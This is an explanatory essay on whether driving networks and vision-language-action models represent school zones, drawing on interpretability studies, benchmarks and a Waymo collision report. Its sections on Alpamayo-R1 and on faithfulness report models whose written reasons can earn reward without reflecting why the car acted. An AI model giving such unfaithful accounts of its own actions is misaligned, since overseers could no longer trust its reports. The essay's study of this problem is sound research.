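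Now we swap along w = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two axes, with the street without a school as the base. The source's component along w is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. The new activations are (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1), so the car slows down. A real school building has no effect on the network's speed, but this result makes it look as if it does. Both the building and the control over speed are in the activations, but the swap created the connection between them.

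Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in real language models. In one experiment, they trained a mapping to make the verb plural when the subject was a woman and singular when it was a man, a rule English doesn't have. Swaps in Pythia-1b still shifted its verbs toward the forms this rule required. In another experiment, they looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and their mapping produced such changes with high accuracy. Simple rotations of the activations had failed, but adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates was enough.

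To test whether the model used those coordinates, they moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For a feature that the model did use, whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. Erasing the two addition coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. So the coordinates could control the answer, but the model hardly needed them. The erasure isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It also doesn't rule out a carry variable in a non-linear form.

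### Restrictions that make a positive result count

To limit what the method itself can contribute, the researcher should choose a simple family of mappings, preferably one direction or a few, before looking at the results. This assumes that the network stores the category in a simple form. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. The assumption looks reasonable for language models so far, but failing to find a linear direction for the school zone would not prove that the category is absent.

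The same direction must then identify school zones on streets and from cues that weren't used to find it. For example, a direction found using roadside beacons in suburbs should also detect a school zone marked by a printed sign near the harbour. The whole procedure should fail on an untrained network, because success there would mean that the result comes from the mapping rather than from anything the network learned.

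Finally, activations should naturally vary from input to input along the direction that changes the plan, and erasing that direction should change the plan more than erasing a random one. If the car uses the category, it would no longer slow at a flashing beacon on an empty school street after the erasure. It should still slow for the crowd on a market street. If it doesn't, the researcher has probably erased the wider category of slow streets with pedestrians.

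## What has been found inside driving networks

Researchers have only recently begun to apply these methods to driving networks. They have found features for speed, turning, cars ahead and lane markings, and some of these affect the planned path. No published study appears to report a feature for school zones. This is only weak evidence that driving networks lack the concept, because nobody seems to have tested for it, and the camera-based planner that researchers have studied most closely lacks most of the information that defines a school zone.

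### Concepts that the designers supplied

Engineers built the readable concepts into the early driving networks that had them. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from an image, then computes its output from that list. If the designers put "school zone" on the list and label enough examples, one unit will learn to represent it, more or less accurately. Such a model can show that a network can learn the category from labels, but not that a network would form it by learning to drive.

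*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) describes a model that looks at the last frame of a driving video and predicts which of four actions are appropriate: going forward, stopping, moving left or moving right. The model used 21 labelled concepts, such as "traffic light is green", and nine additional units with no labels. The extra units helped to raise the average F1 score for actions from 0.610 to 0.658, where 1 means catching every case without a false alarm. The average F1 for the labelled concepts was only 0.342. In one picture, an unlabelled unit responded to a traffic sign, the signals and the cars in front all at once. Sawada and Nakamura describe this as several human concepts tangled together, but it could also be read as a single category that the network formed itself, "reasons to slow down ahead".

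*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labels with 643 sentences describing traffic scenes, some written by GPT-3.5 and some adapted from human descriptions. A network trained on images and captions scored how well each sentence matched each frame. A second network used these scores and the car's recent motion to predict the steering angle and the distance to the car in front. Crowdworkers found at least one correct sentence among the top three in 90% or more of the clips.

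But the predictions may not have depended on what the sentences mean. On one dataset, 100 sentences picked at random gave an average distance error of 0.22, against 0.97 for the full list. The similarity scores could be serving only as coordinates. The image embeddings in the comparison had 512 numbers, so 643 scores may be enough to work out an embedding's direction, including details that no sentence mentions. Echterhoff and colleagues also suspected that their images, at 224 by 224 pixels, were too coarse to tell different kinds of street signs apart.

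Designers have continued to supply concepts in later models. The planner in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) has a concept layer trained on labelled driving scenarios.

### Positions and speeds

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for information that driving networks were never explicitly trained to label. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, they used linear probes to test whether the networks predict where nearby vehicles will be in one to four seconds. These networks receive vehicle positions instead of camera images. They divided the area around the car into 64 cells and trained one probe to find a vehicle's future cell from the activations, and another to find it from the raw inputs. The probe on the activations generally did better, so training had made future positions easier to read. Most of the gain was in simple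 situations such as driving straight. In simulated near-collisions, the information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared too late.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the activations to correct a wrong prediction about another vehicle, and the car's own plan moved towards a safer path. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it links one represented quantity to another. However, they read the new plan out of the activations with a second probe, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the driving changed.

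All these quantities describe road geometry. Two of the three networks were trained without any scenes that had traffic lights, because of a limitation in the simulator, so they didn't even have to learn what a red light requires. *Words in Motion* (2024) also focuses on physical features, and finds speed, acceleration, direction and the type of road user in networks that forecast traffic.

### A planner with one camera

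Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied an end-to-end driving network in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. The network receives one image from a front camera, a record of the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route command to go straight, left or right. It converts the command and the motion record into a vector of 384 numbers called the query. Four blocks of layers then add information from the image to the query. The network uses the result to generate 50 possible paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one it scores best. After training on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset, its chosen path was on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's.

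Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to approximate the final query as a sum of at most 24 features from a dictionary of 384. They then grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. The four resulting groups were most active in slow straight driving, fast straight driving, slow left turns and slow right turns, respectively. A different grouping method placed 94.3% of the features in the same groups. When they assigned each scene to its most active group, that group matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes.

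This is weak evidence of a learned category, because the route command was one of the inputs. A probe on the raw inputs could score 100% by copying the command, so by Jeon and colleagues' comparison, training has added nothing. The distinction between slow and fast driving has the same problem, since the motion record includes the car's speed. The groups do show that the query still contains this input information just before the network generates its paths, and that a sparse autoencoder can recover it.

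The 98.3% also needs a baseline. The groups matched 99.8% of the straight commands, 92.9% of the left turns and 86.4% of the right turns. These figures average 98.3% only if between about 78% and 89% of the scenes had straight commands, so a method that always answered "straight" would be right that often.

### How much comes from the picture

To separate the influence of the image, Gagvani and colleagues took 9,000 images and ran each with all three route commands and two artificial motion records. One record was for a stopped car and the other for a car moving steadily at about 13 mph. They then measured how much of the variation in the features came from each input:

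| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1 |
| Motion record | 24.0 |
| Command and motion in combination | 16.9 |
| Image | 14.3 |
| Image in combination with command, motion or both | 18.5 |

In a combination, the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a feature that responds to a red light only when the car is moving contributes to the combination of image and motion. The image plays some part in about a third of the variation, and the other two-thirds does not depend on which image the planner receives.

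A feature can account for a small share of the variation and still matter a great deal. A feature that makes the car stop, but is 1 in only one scene out of 200 and 0 in the rest, has about a fiftieth of the variance of a feature that is 1 in half the scenes. The shares also depend on the test values, and a wider range of speeds would probably have given the motion record a larger share.

The edited images are more informative. Gagvani and colleagues used an image-editing model to produce matched pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under test, with the same command and motion record. The main analysis used 193 pairs in which a green light became red, 95 in which a red light became green, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one example, turning the light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, the added stop sign shortened the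 planned path. The route command can't explain these changes, but editing errors sometimes can. In one failed edit, the editing model added a stop sign but also warped the scene and deleted parked cars.

Gagvani and colleagues next asked whether the features that respond to these edits also control the brakes. If they do, then increasing a feature that becomes more active when a light turns red should make the car brake harder. They increased one feature at a time and measured the change in braking in the planned path. Across the three edits that should make a car stop, the direction of a feature's response matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases. The correlation was 0.172, so the visual response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the braking effect.

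Even the 61% may overstate the connection. Two unrelated quantities agree in sign half the time if each is as often positive as negative, but more often if both are mostly positive or both mostly negative. If 70% of features responded positively to an edit and 70% increased braking, with no connection between the two, the signs would match for 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of features. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to the picture don't have a clear effect on braking.

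Some features have reliable effects. Increasing feature 137 increased braking in the planned path in every scene tested, by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. But this feature belongs to the group for fast, straight driving, and its effect on braking doesn't reveal what it represents. The experiment also only increased features and never erased them, so it can't show that the planner would fail to brake if one were removed.

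In a last experiment, Gagvani and colleagues used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 paths, which reduced its error by 3.44%. The same correction based on the raw activations reduced it by 2.74%. The autoencoder computes its features from those activations, so the features can't contain any information that the activations lack, but they seem to represent it in a form that is easier to use.

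### What this planner could know about a school zone

No analysis could find the whole category in this planner, because its inputs don't contain enough information. It has no clock, no map and no earlier images. What it could tell depends on where the car is:

| Condition | Approaching the start sign | Halfway through, with no sign in view |
|---|---|---|
| An authority has designated the road | if the sign identifies a school zone | no |
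| A beacon is flashing | if the lamp is lit in this frame | no |
| The time is within hours printed on a sign | no | no |
| Children are present | if they are visible | if they are visible |

The column for the start sign is optimistic. The planner crops its image to a square 512 pixels wide and divides it into patches 16 pixels wide. If the square covers 50 degrees, a sign 60 centimetres wide is about 7 pixels across at 50 metres and 18 pixels at 20 metres. That might be enough to make out its shape and colour, but hardly enough to read the words "when flashing". Gagvani and colleagues also kept the part of the network that first processes the image fixed after earlier, more general training, so if that part discards the sign, training on driving can't recover it.

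The motion record doesn't replace the missing images. It covers only four seconds, in which a car at 20 mph travels about 36 metres, or 117 feet. The start sign should be at least 200 feet before the school grounds or crossing, so by the time the car gets there, the record no longer includes the moment it passed the sign. Even a record that included that moment would show only how the driver reacted, and braking from 35 to 20 mph could also be a reaction to a speed bump or a slow lorry.

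After four seconds, the braking has dropped out of the record, which then shows only steady driving at 20 mph. This can make the planner look better informed than it is. Gagvani and colleagues tested it on recordings of human driving. If the human driver knows about the school zone and keeps to 20 mph, the planner can get the speed right by copying it, even without the concept of a school zone. This is the copycat problem again. A car that followed its own plans would not have a human driver's speed to copy.

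At most, this planner could represent that a school sign, a lit beacon or a child is in view. Halfway through a school zone, it could not represent that the car is still inside the zone. This limit comes from the design Gagvani and colleagues chose, partly to keep the analysis simple, and does not apply to end-to-end driving networks in general. A planner with a map or a longer memory could have the missing information.

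### A car ahead and the traffic light

A network can receive information without using it. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two other end-to-end planners, iPad and GTRS. They found that removing the rear camera's image did not change iPad's features, so the network seemed to have learned to ignore that camera. A planner with a school-zone map could also learn to ignore the map, particularly if the human drivers in its training data often ignored the school-zone speed limit.

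GTRS also chooses among candidate paths, but it predicts separate scores for criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder on the vector from which GTRS computes these scores. They named each feature mainly by looking at the scenes that activated it most. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns.

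GTRS receives images from two moments side by side. In one scene, two features responded to the car ahead at different moments, which suggests that the network keeps earlier and later observations separate. Remembering a school sign would require something similar, but over a much longer time.

Motzkus and Bernhard replaced a feature's value with its average and measured how much each score changed. One of the "car ahead" features, number 58, affected the traffic-light score. They attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close in front often means that there is a junction or a traffic light. GTRS therefore appears to score compliance with traffic lights partly by a cue that usually accompanies them. A planner that relied on the presence of a crossing guard to determine whether the school limit applies would be using a similar correlation.

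Using the car ahead can be reasonable. If a lorry hides the light, a stopped car is good evidence that the light is red, and a careful human would use it too. The shortcut becomes a problem when the network gives the car ahead more weight than a light in plain view, for instance when the other driver runs a red light. The average change in a score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The traffic-light score measures the absence of a violation, so it is highest when there is no traffic light. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that this makes it harder to interpret, since methods that search for strong activations are better at finding something present than something absent. A score for obeying school limits would have the same difficulty, because it would be highest on nearly every street. None of the scores they report for GTRS concerns speed limits, so the school limit probably mattered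 in the network's training only for imitating human drivers.

Motzkus and Bernhard also removed three features from GTRS by setting them to zero. They had found that one of these lowered several scores, and that the other two were closely correlated with it. The paths that GTRS then chose scored as follows:

| Measure | All features | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
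| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Without the autoencoder, GTRS scored 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder had therefore lowered its score by about 0.03, and the whole procedure improved it by about 0.07, not 0.10. The planner's choices still changed, so at least some of the three features affect its driving. But Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the features stand for, and they report no comparison with removing three features at random.

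The fall in progress suggests that the planner became more cautious overall. General caution could also improve a car's behaviour near schools without giving it any way to tell school zones from other streets.

### No reported school-zone feature

Neither of the 2026 studies that used sparse autoencoders on end-to-end planners reports a feature for school zones, school signs or school beacons. Gagvani and colleagues' long appendices don't mention one either. These studies could easily have missed such a feature, so a driving network may still have one.

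When Gagvani and colleagues grouped the features, they left out those active in fewer than 0.5% of the test scenes, or about 530 out of 106,360. This excluded 125 of the 384 features, of which 44 were never active and 81 responded to something uncommon. A feature for school signs could well be that rare. The image edits wouldn't have revealed it, because the editing system could change only traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs.

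Motzkus and Bernhard named only a sample of their features, and they think it is generally not feasible to build a complete dictionary in which every feature has a clear meaning. They also warn that a large dictionary may memorise particular scenes, because their dataset contains many frames from the same drives and places. A feature that was active only near a school might therefore represent one particular street rather than school zones in general.

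*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which tests models' answers, includes a "School Zone Time Window" scenario in which the expected action depends on the country. In the United States, the car should obey the reduced limit when the lights are flashing, while in India it should slow to 25 km/h or less on approaching a school zone. A correct answer would show that a model can connect the scene with the local rule, but not which features it used or whether its driving would follow the rule.

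In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of street scenes that were identical except for one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They then trained linear probes on the activations of six small models that take both images and text. The probes could easily detect an object's presence from the middle layers of the vision component onwards, but the direction it faced was often harder to detect. Sometimes a probe could read the right information from the activations even though the model gave the wrong answer. By analogy, finding a school beacon in a model's activations wouldn't guarantee that the model could report it.

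Theodoridis and colleagues also found that even an object's presence quickly became harder to detect as the object got further away. This matters for a sign at the start of a school zone, because the car has to slow down before it reaches the sign. Braking from 35 to 20 mph at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared takes about 55 metres. At that distance, under the earlier assumption about the camera's view, the sign would be only about 6 pixels wide in Gagvani and colleagues' planner.

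## Whether a learned category transfers and combines

A driving network could have a feature for the school signs in its training data and still miss a hand-lettered notice outside a school. It could also recognise both a school zone and a holiday notice, but still slow down for the empty school as if classes were in session. The three views disagree about whether a learned category can extend to new cues and combine with other categories. The best-controlled experiments on this use simple shapes instead of streets, so the experimenter can control exactly what the network sees in training.

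### Same and different

The relation "same" doesn't depend on any particular colour or shape, much as a school zone doesn't depend on any particular building. In the usual test, a network has to classify two abstract shapes in one image as "same" or "different". Earlier studies suggested that image networks fail to learn this relation. Much of that work used convolutional networks and tested them only on the kinds of images they had trained on.

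Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, compared several architectures, kinds of pretraining and sets of training images, and also tested the networks on unfamiliar kinds of images. Some pretrained transformers (networks built around attention) were nearly perfect on the unfamiliar images. Transfer was best when the training shapes had no colour or texture, perhaps because the network then couldn't use either as a shortcut. Recorded driving has no similarly simplified examples of school zones, because the recordings also include the buildings, fences and children.

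*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) also sets transformers a harder task. Each image contains two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Two red squares beside two blue circles therefore count as "same". To solve the task using the relation between objects, the network has to classify each pair as matching or not, then compare the two results. A school-zone rule needs a similar second step, because it combines the results of two earlier classifications, "inside a zone" and "beacon flashing".

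### A familiar relation on a new attribute

In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) tested how well networks recombine what they have learned. They used puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test built from abstract figures. Each row of three panels follows one rule, which applies a relation to an attribute. Under "constant shape", for example, the shape stays the same while the number and position of the objects can vary.

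The networks trained on 400,000 rows, learning to classify them by rule for 35 of the 40 rules. The other five rules tested transfer. For example, a network might have trained on "constant number" and on a different rule about shape, but never on "constant shape". In each test, the network received a sample row and two choices, one of which followed the sample's rule. Its answer was the choice whose embedding was closer to the sample's. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%, and comparing the raw inputs gives 47.5%.

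All four networks beat chance. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), which applies one shared relational module across attributes, did best, followed by a vision transformer, which beat a convolutional network and an older relational design. On 130 puzzles, SCL's average error was 26.8%. Twenty-five people, who each answered 60 of the puzzles with no time limit, had an average error of 27.0%. The comparison is uneven, since SCL had trained on most of the rules and the people had only their general experience. But unless these people lacked the concept of sameness, their errors show that someone can have a concept and still transfer it imperfectly.

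Shang and colleagues could predict the errors from activation geometry. The embeddings of all rows that follow one rule form a cloud. For two rules, the main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

SNR = (d² + b) / √(1/D + o).

Here d² is the squared distance between the clouds' centres, relative to the size of the first cloud, and b is the difference in size between the clouds. D is the effective number of dimensions in which the first cloud spreads, and o measures how far both clouds spread along the line between their centres. The predicted error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR. It is 50% at an SNR of 0 and about 16% at an SNR of 1.

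The predictions closely matched the measured errors in all four networks, which supports the view that a category's usefulness depends on its place in activation space. But the study also partly supports the sceptic's view. During training, the clouds for the five unseen rules moved increasingly into the 35 directions that best described the training rules. If driving networks do this too, a new kind of school zone will be distinguishable mainly along directions that were already useful for copying drivers. Those directions might represent pedestrians and speed but not the zone's designation.

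Good performance on familiar cases didn't guarantee transfer either. All the networks except SCL had particular trouble extending arithmetic relations to new attributes, although they were quite accurate at classifying new rows under the arithmetic rules they had trained on. A car could likewise respond correctly to every beacon on familiar streets but be unable to apply the same rule to a printed timetable.

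### What training on text could add

A vision-language-action model is built on a base model that learned partly from text, so recorded driving isn't its only source of knowledge about school zones. It might therefore interpret a hand-lettered notice correctly even if the driving data contained none. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) says that vision-language models can adapt to unfamiliar traffic rules, but that road works pose problems that ordinary streets and highways don't. Road works resemble school zones in that signs and temporary rules change what a driver may do on an otherwise unchanged road.

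NVIDIA describes a model of this kind in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In the main experiments, its input is two seconds of images from two forward cameras, a 120-degree camera and a 30-degree telephoto, plus a record of the car's motion. It can also take text, such as a route instruction. If the telephoto image is 448 pixels wide, a size NVIDIA gives as an example, a 60-centimetre sign 55 metres away is about 9 pixels across. That is larger than in the single-camera planner's image but still too small for reading a plaque.

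The model converts all this into a sequence of vectors and passes them to Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on questions about the physical world. Cosmos-Reason writes a short reason, for instance that the car should nudge right to avoid construction barriers. A separate component then generates the path as a list a of accelerations and curvatures, one pair for each of 64 moments a tenth of a second apart. It starts from random numbers and improves them in small steps:

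a ← a + δ · v(a, o, reason).

Here o stands for the images and the motion record, v is the correction the component computes, and δ is the step size. With δ = 0.2, this takes five steps. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason.

The written reason may not explain the path. In the formula, the correction v depends directly on o as well as on the reason, so the component could plan from the images alone.

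Knowledge from text doesn't solve the memory problem. The model's input includes only two seconds of images, so the start sign is no longer in it when the car reaches the school grounds. The reasoning the model wrote when it passed the sign might have served as a memory, but the sequence that NVIDIA describes doesn't include earlier reasoning.

### How the model learns to give reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* used about 700,000 video segments labelled with a driving decision, its causes and a sentence connecting them. GPT-5 and similar models wrote most of the labels, and people wrote or checked roughly a tenth. The lists of decisions, causes and scenarios include school-bus rules but not school zones. The list of causes is open-ended, so a labeller could have added school zones as a cause.

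Two of the labelling rules make a school zone less likely to be labelled as the cause of a driving decision. Every cause has to be visible in the two seconds before the decision, which excludes a sign at the start of the zone that the car passed earlier. Labellers also have to choose the immediate cause over the background condition. In NVIDIA's example, when a car stops behind another at a red light, the cause is the car ahead. By the same logic, when a car slows for a child in a school zone, the cause is the child. These rules keep things that weren't visible out of the model's explanations, but they could also train it to attribute school-zone driving to the things that usually accompany a school zone rather than to the zone itself.

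After this training by imitation, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs and training favours those with higher rewards. One reward was a grade from 0 to 5, given by another model that compared the written reason with a reference. Another was for consistency. A program classified the path as a series of simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and looked for the intended behaviour in the reason. The reward was 1 if they matched in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The smallest version of the model, with half a billion parameters, gave these results:

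| Training | Path error (m) | Grade of reason | Consistency | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Plus reward for the reason | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Plus rewards for reason and consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Plus rewards for reason, consistency and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

When only the reason was rewarded, the sentences got much better but the paths matched them less often. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence about the driving. The consistency reward made the paths and sentences match more often, but it checks only whether the car does what the sentence says it will do. If the model writes "slow down for the school zone" and the car slows because of a pedestrian, the model still gets the full reward.

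### Answers from the image or from the wording

Question-and-answer tests have a related weakness, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. A model can answer "The beacon outside the school is flashing. What should the car do?" without a picture. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that can expose this weakness. It has 20,498 questions and 19,200 frames, and it tests models in 17 settings, with clean images, corrupted images or only text. If a model scores about as well without the image as with it, its score isn't evidence that it can see what matters.

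Sensible defaults can also look like understanding. *DriveAction* (2025) examined GPT-4.1's choices with and without information about the scene. Without it, the model generally chose to stop and wait at traffic lights, which is right whenever the light is red. A model can similarly default to "slow down near the school" without being able to tell a flashing beacon from a dark one.

Knowing the rule is different from following it. *DriveQA* (2025) is modelled on the written test for learner drivers and covers traffic regulations, signs and right of way. As with the school-hours scenario in *GeoDrive-Bench*, correct answers don't show that the network would follow the rule when driving, since a learner can pass the written test and still drive past the beacon without slowing. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) instead puts symbolic traffic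 rules into the reward, so training directly rewards compliance. That could improve a car's driving without making it any better at stating the rules.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests both models' answers and their paths. Its 7,285 questions distinguish things that affect the car now, things that would affect it after a small change, and things that are merely visible. A pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk belongs to the second group, and so would a school beacon that is about to start flashing. The best of 13 models, the general model Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, while guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5, a later driving model with the same language backbone, got 36.9%.

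Since that is below chance, ignorance alone can't explain it. Chembu and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't parse it, so part of the loss may come from the form of the answers. Still, another driving model scored only 2.3 percentage points below its general counterpart. What a model learned from text can therefore survive training to drive, but it doesn't always.

Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to the error of the planned paths (r = −0.1). This is weak evidence that language and driving are separate, because with so few models a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, which is consistent with a fairly strong link. A comparison between models also can't show whether the path depends on the reason within any one of them.

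### Changing the reason

A more direct test is to change the written reason, keep the images the same, and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They deleted the reason, rewrote its decision, or inserted a decision from another scene. Because any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The average displacements of the path, in metres, were:

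| Model and dataset | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its reason had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, but a contrary decision pulled the path away. The reason seems to add little to what the path component already gets from the images, but can still influence the path. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only from examples, and Alpamayo-1.5 differs only in also having had reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning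 probably made the path more sensitive to the meaning of the reason.

Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak because the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding standard, because changing the instruction from "nudge right" to "nudge left" may move the car by only a metre or so, while blanking the cameras may make it plan a completely different route.

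Speed would make a better test for school zones. Suppose a car is doing 35 mph and we insert "a school beacon is flashing, so slow to 20 mph". If the car brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared to 20 mph and holds that speed, its path over the next 6.4 seconds will be about 28 metres shorter than at a constant 35 mph, a difference that would be easy to detect.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models moved in the direction they had stated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, but inserting another scene's decision moved its path barely a centimetre more than a paraphrase did. So the path can agree with the stated reason without depending on its content. They could agree because both follow the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives as input.

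Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes. This looks no better than chance, but the check used only the end of the six-second path. NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary shift, so the car may have returned to the middle of the lane by then. A bend in the road could also put the endpoint on the wrong side. NVIDIA's consistency score compares actions along the path, so this result doesn't directly contradict it.

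Manalu and colleagues edited the camera frames to remove the object named in a model's reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and then ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so the reasons do depend on what is in the images. The path didn't always change with the reason. In one scene, erasing a stopped truck changed Alpamayo-1.5's reason from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but the path stayed roughly the same.

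### Two readings of a written reason

If a model writes "slow down, school zone" and the car slows down, the school zone category may have caused the slowing, or the car may have slowed for another reason and the sentence may only be a plausible remark.

Some evidence supports the first reading. The sentences depend on the image, and Alpamayo-1.5's path depends on the sentences. Reasons also seem to help with driving. In difficult scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* reports an error of 0.868 metres for a model that learned to write reasons and 0.994 metres for one that learned only paths, using the best of six paths for each.

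But Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a reason can be useful without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model chose its action. Writing reasons in training might improve the network's activations even if the path component later ignores the sentence. On 200 samples, they compared Alpamayo's outputs before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged the reasons. The path often improved when the reason stayed much the same or got worse.

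Foutter and colleagues also prove that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness in their strict sense, which requires the scene to influence the action only through the written steps. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right. They then trained a critic to detect mismatches between the scene, the written steps and the path, and used its scores as a reward. The resulting model responded to rare synthetic scenes 1.6 times as well as a leading model, but a critic that scores consistency can't show that the steps are faithful.

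A model can also have a concept without meeting their strict sense. A driver may brake for a school beacon before putting anything into words. If a passenger then persuades her to say that she braked for a dog, she still braked for the beacon. Similarly, a model's internal category could produce both the sentence and the path, without the path depending on the sentence. Editing the sentence would then not change the path, even though the category was governing the driving.

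An edited sentence therefore can't distinguish this case from one in which the category produces only the sentence and a nearby pedestrian determines the speed. To do that, a researcher has to change the beacon in the image, or the corresponding direction in the activations, and measure the planned speed. Testing transfer requires the same measurement with cues absent from the driving data. If the car slows for a hand-lettered school notice but not for one that adds "closed until September", the model is combining categories in its driving, whatever reason it writes.

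## What driving behaviour near schools shows

Robotaxis drive past real schools every day, and much more is public about their behaviour there than about their activations. But a failure near a school and a safe trip past one are both weak evidence about whether the car has the concept of a school zone. Two cases involving Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, illustrate this.

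### A collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left, and was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of five cars in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran across the street from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

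Waymo published its account five days later. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) quotes the company as saying that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo attributes the 14 mph figure to a peer-reviewed model. The Robot Report noted that this was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

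Even if both figures are right, they mainly compare reactions. If the car and the human both brake at 0.8 g, the human who hits the girl at 14 mph has started braking only about a quarter of a second later. The comparison leaves out how fast a careful driver would have been going before the girl appeared. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have had to lose only 15² = 225, so it would have stopped before reaching her. A car doing 25 mph, the limit at that spot, would have hit her at about 19. (This is a rough calculation, since the girl was moving too.)

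The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, is asking about this earlier choice of speed. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the inquiry on 28 January, mentions the drop-off hour, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The agency is asking whether the car was cautious enough in these circumstances, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones at such times, and whether the cars obey the posted limits. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), published on 9 November, mentions the inquiry but gives no outcome.

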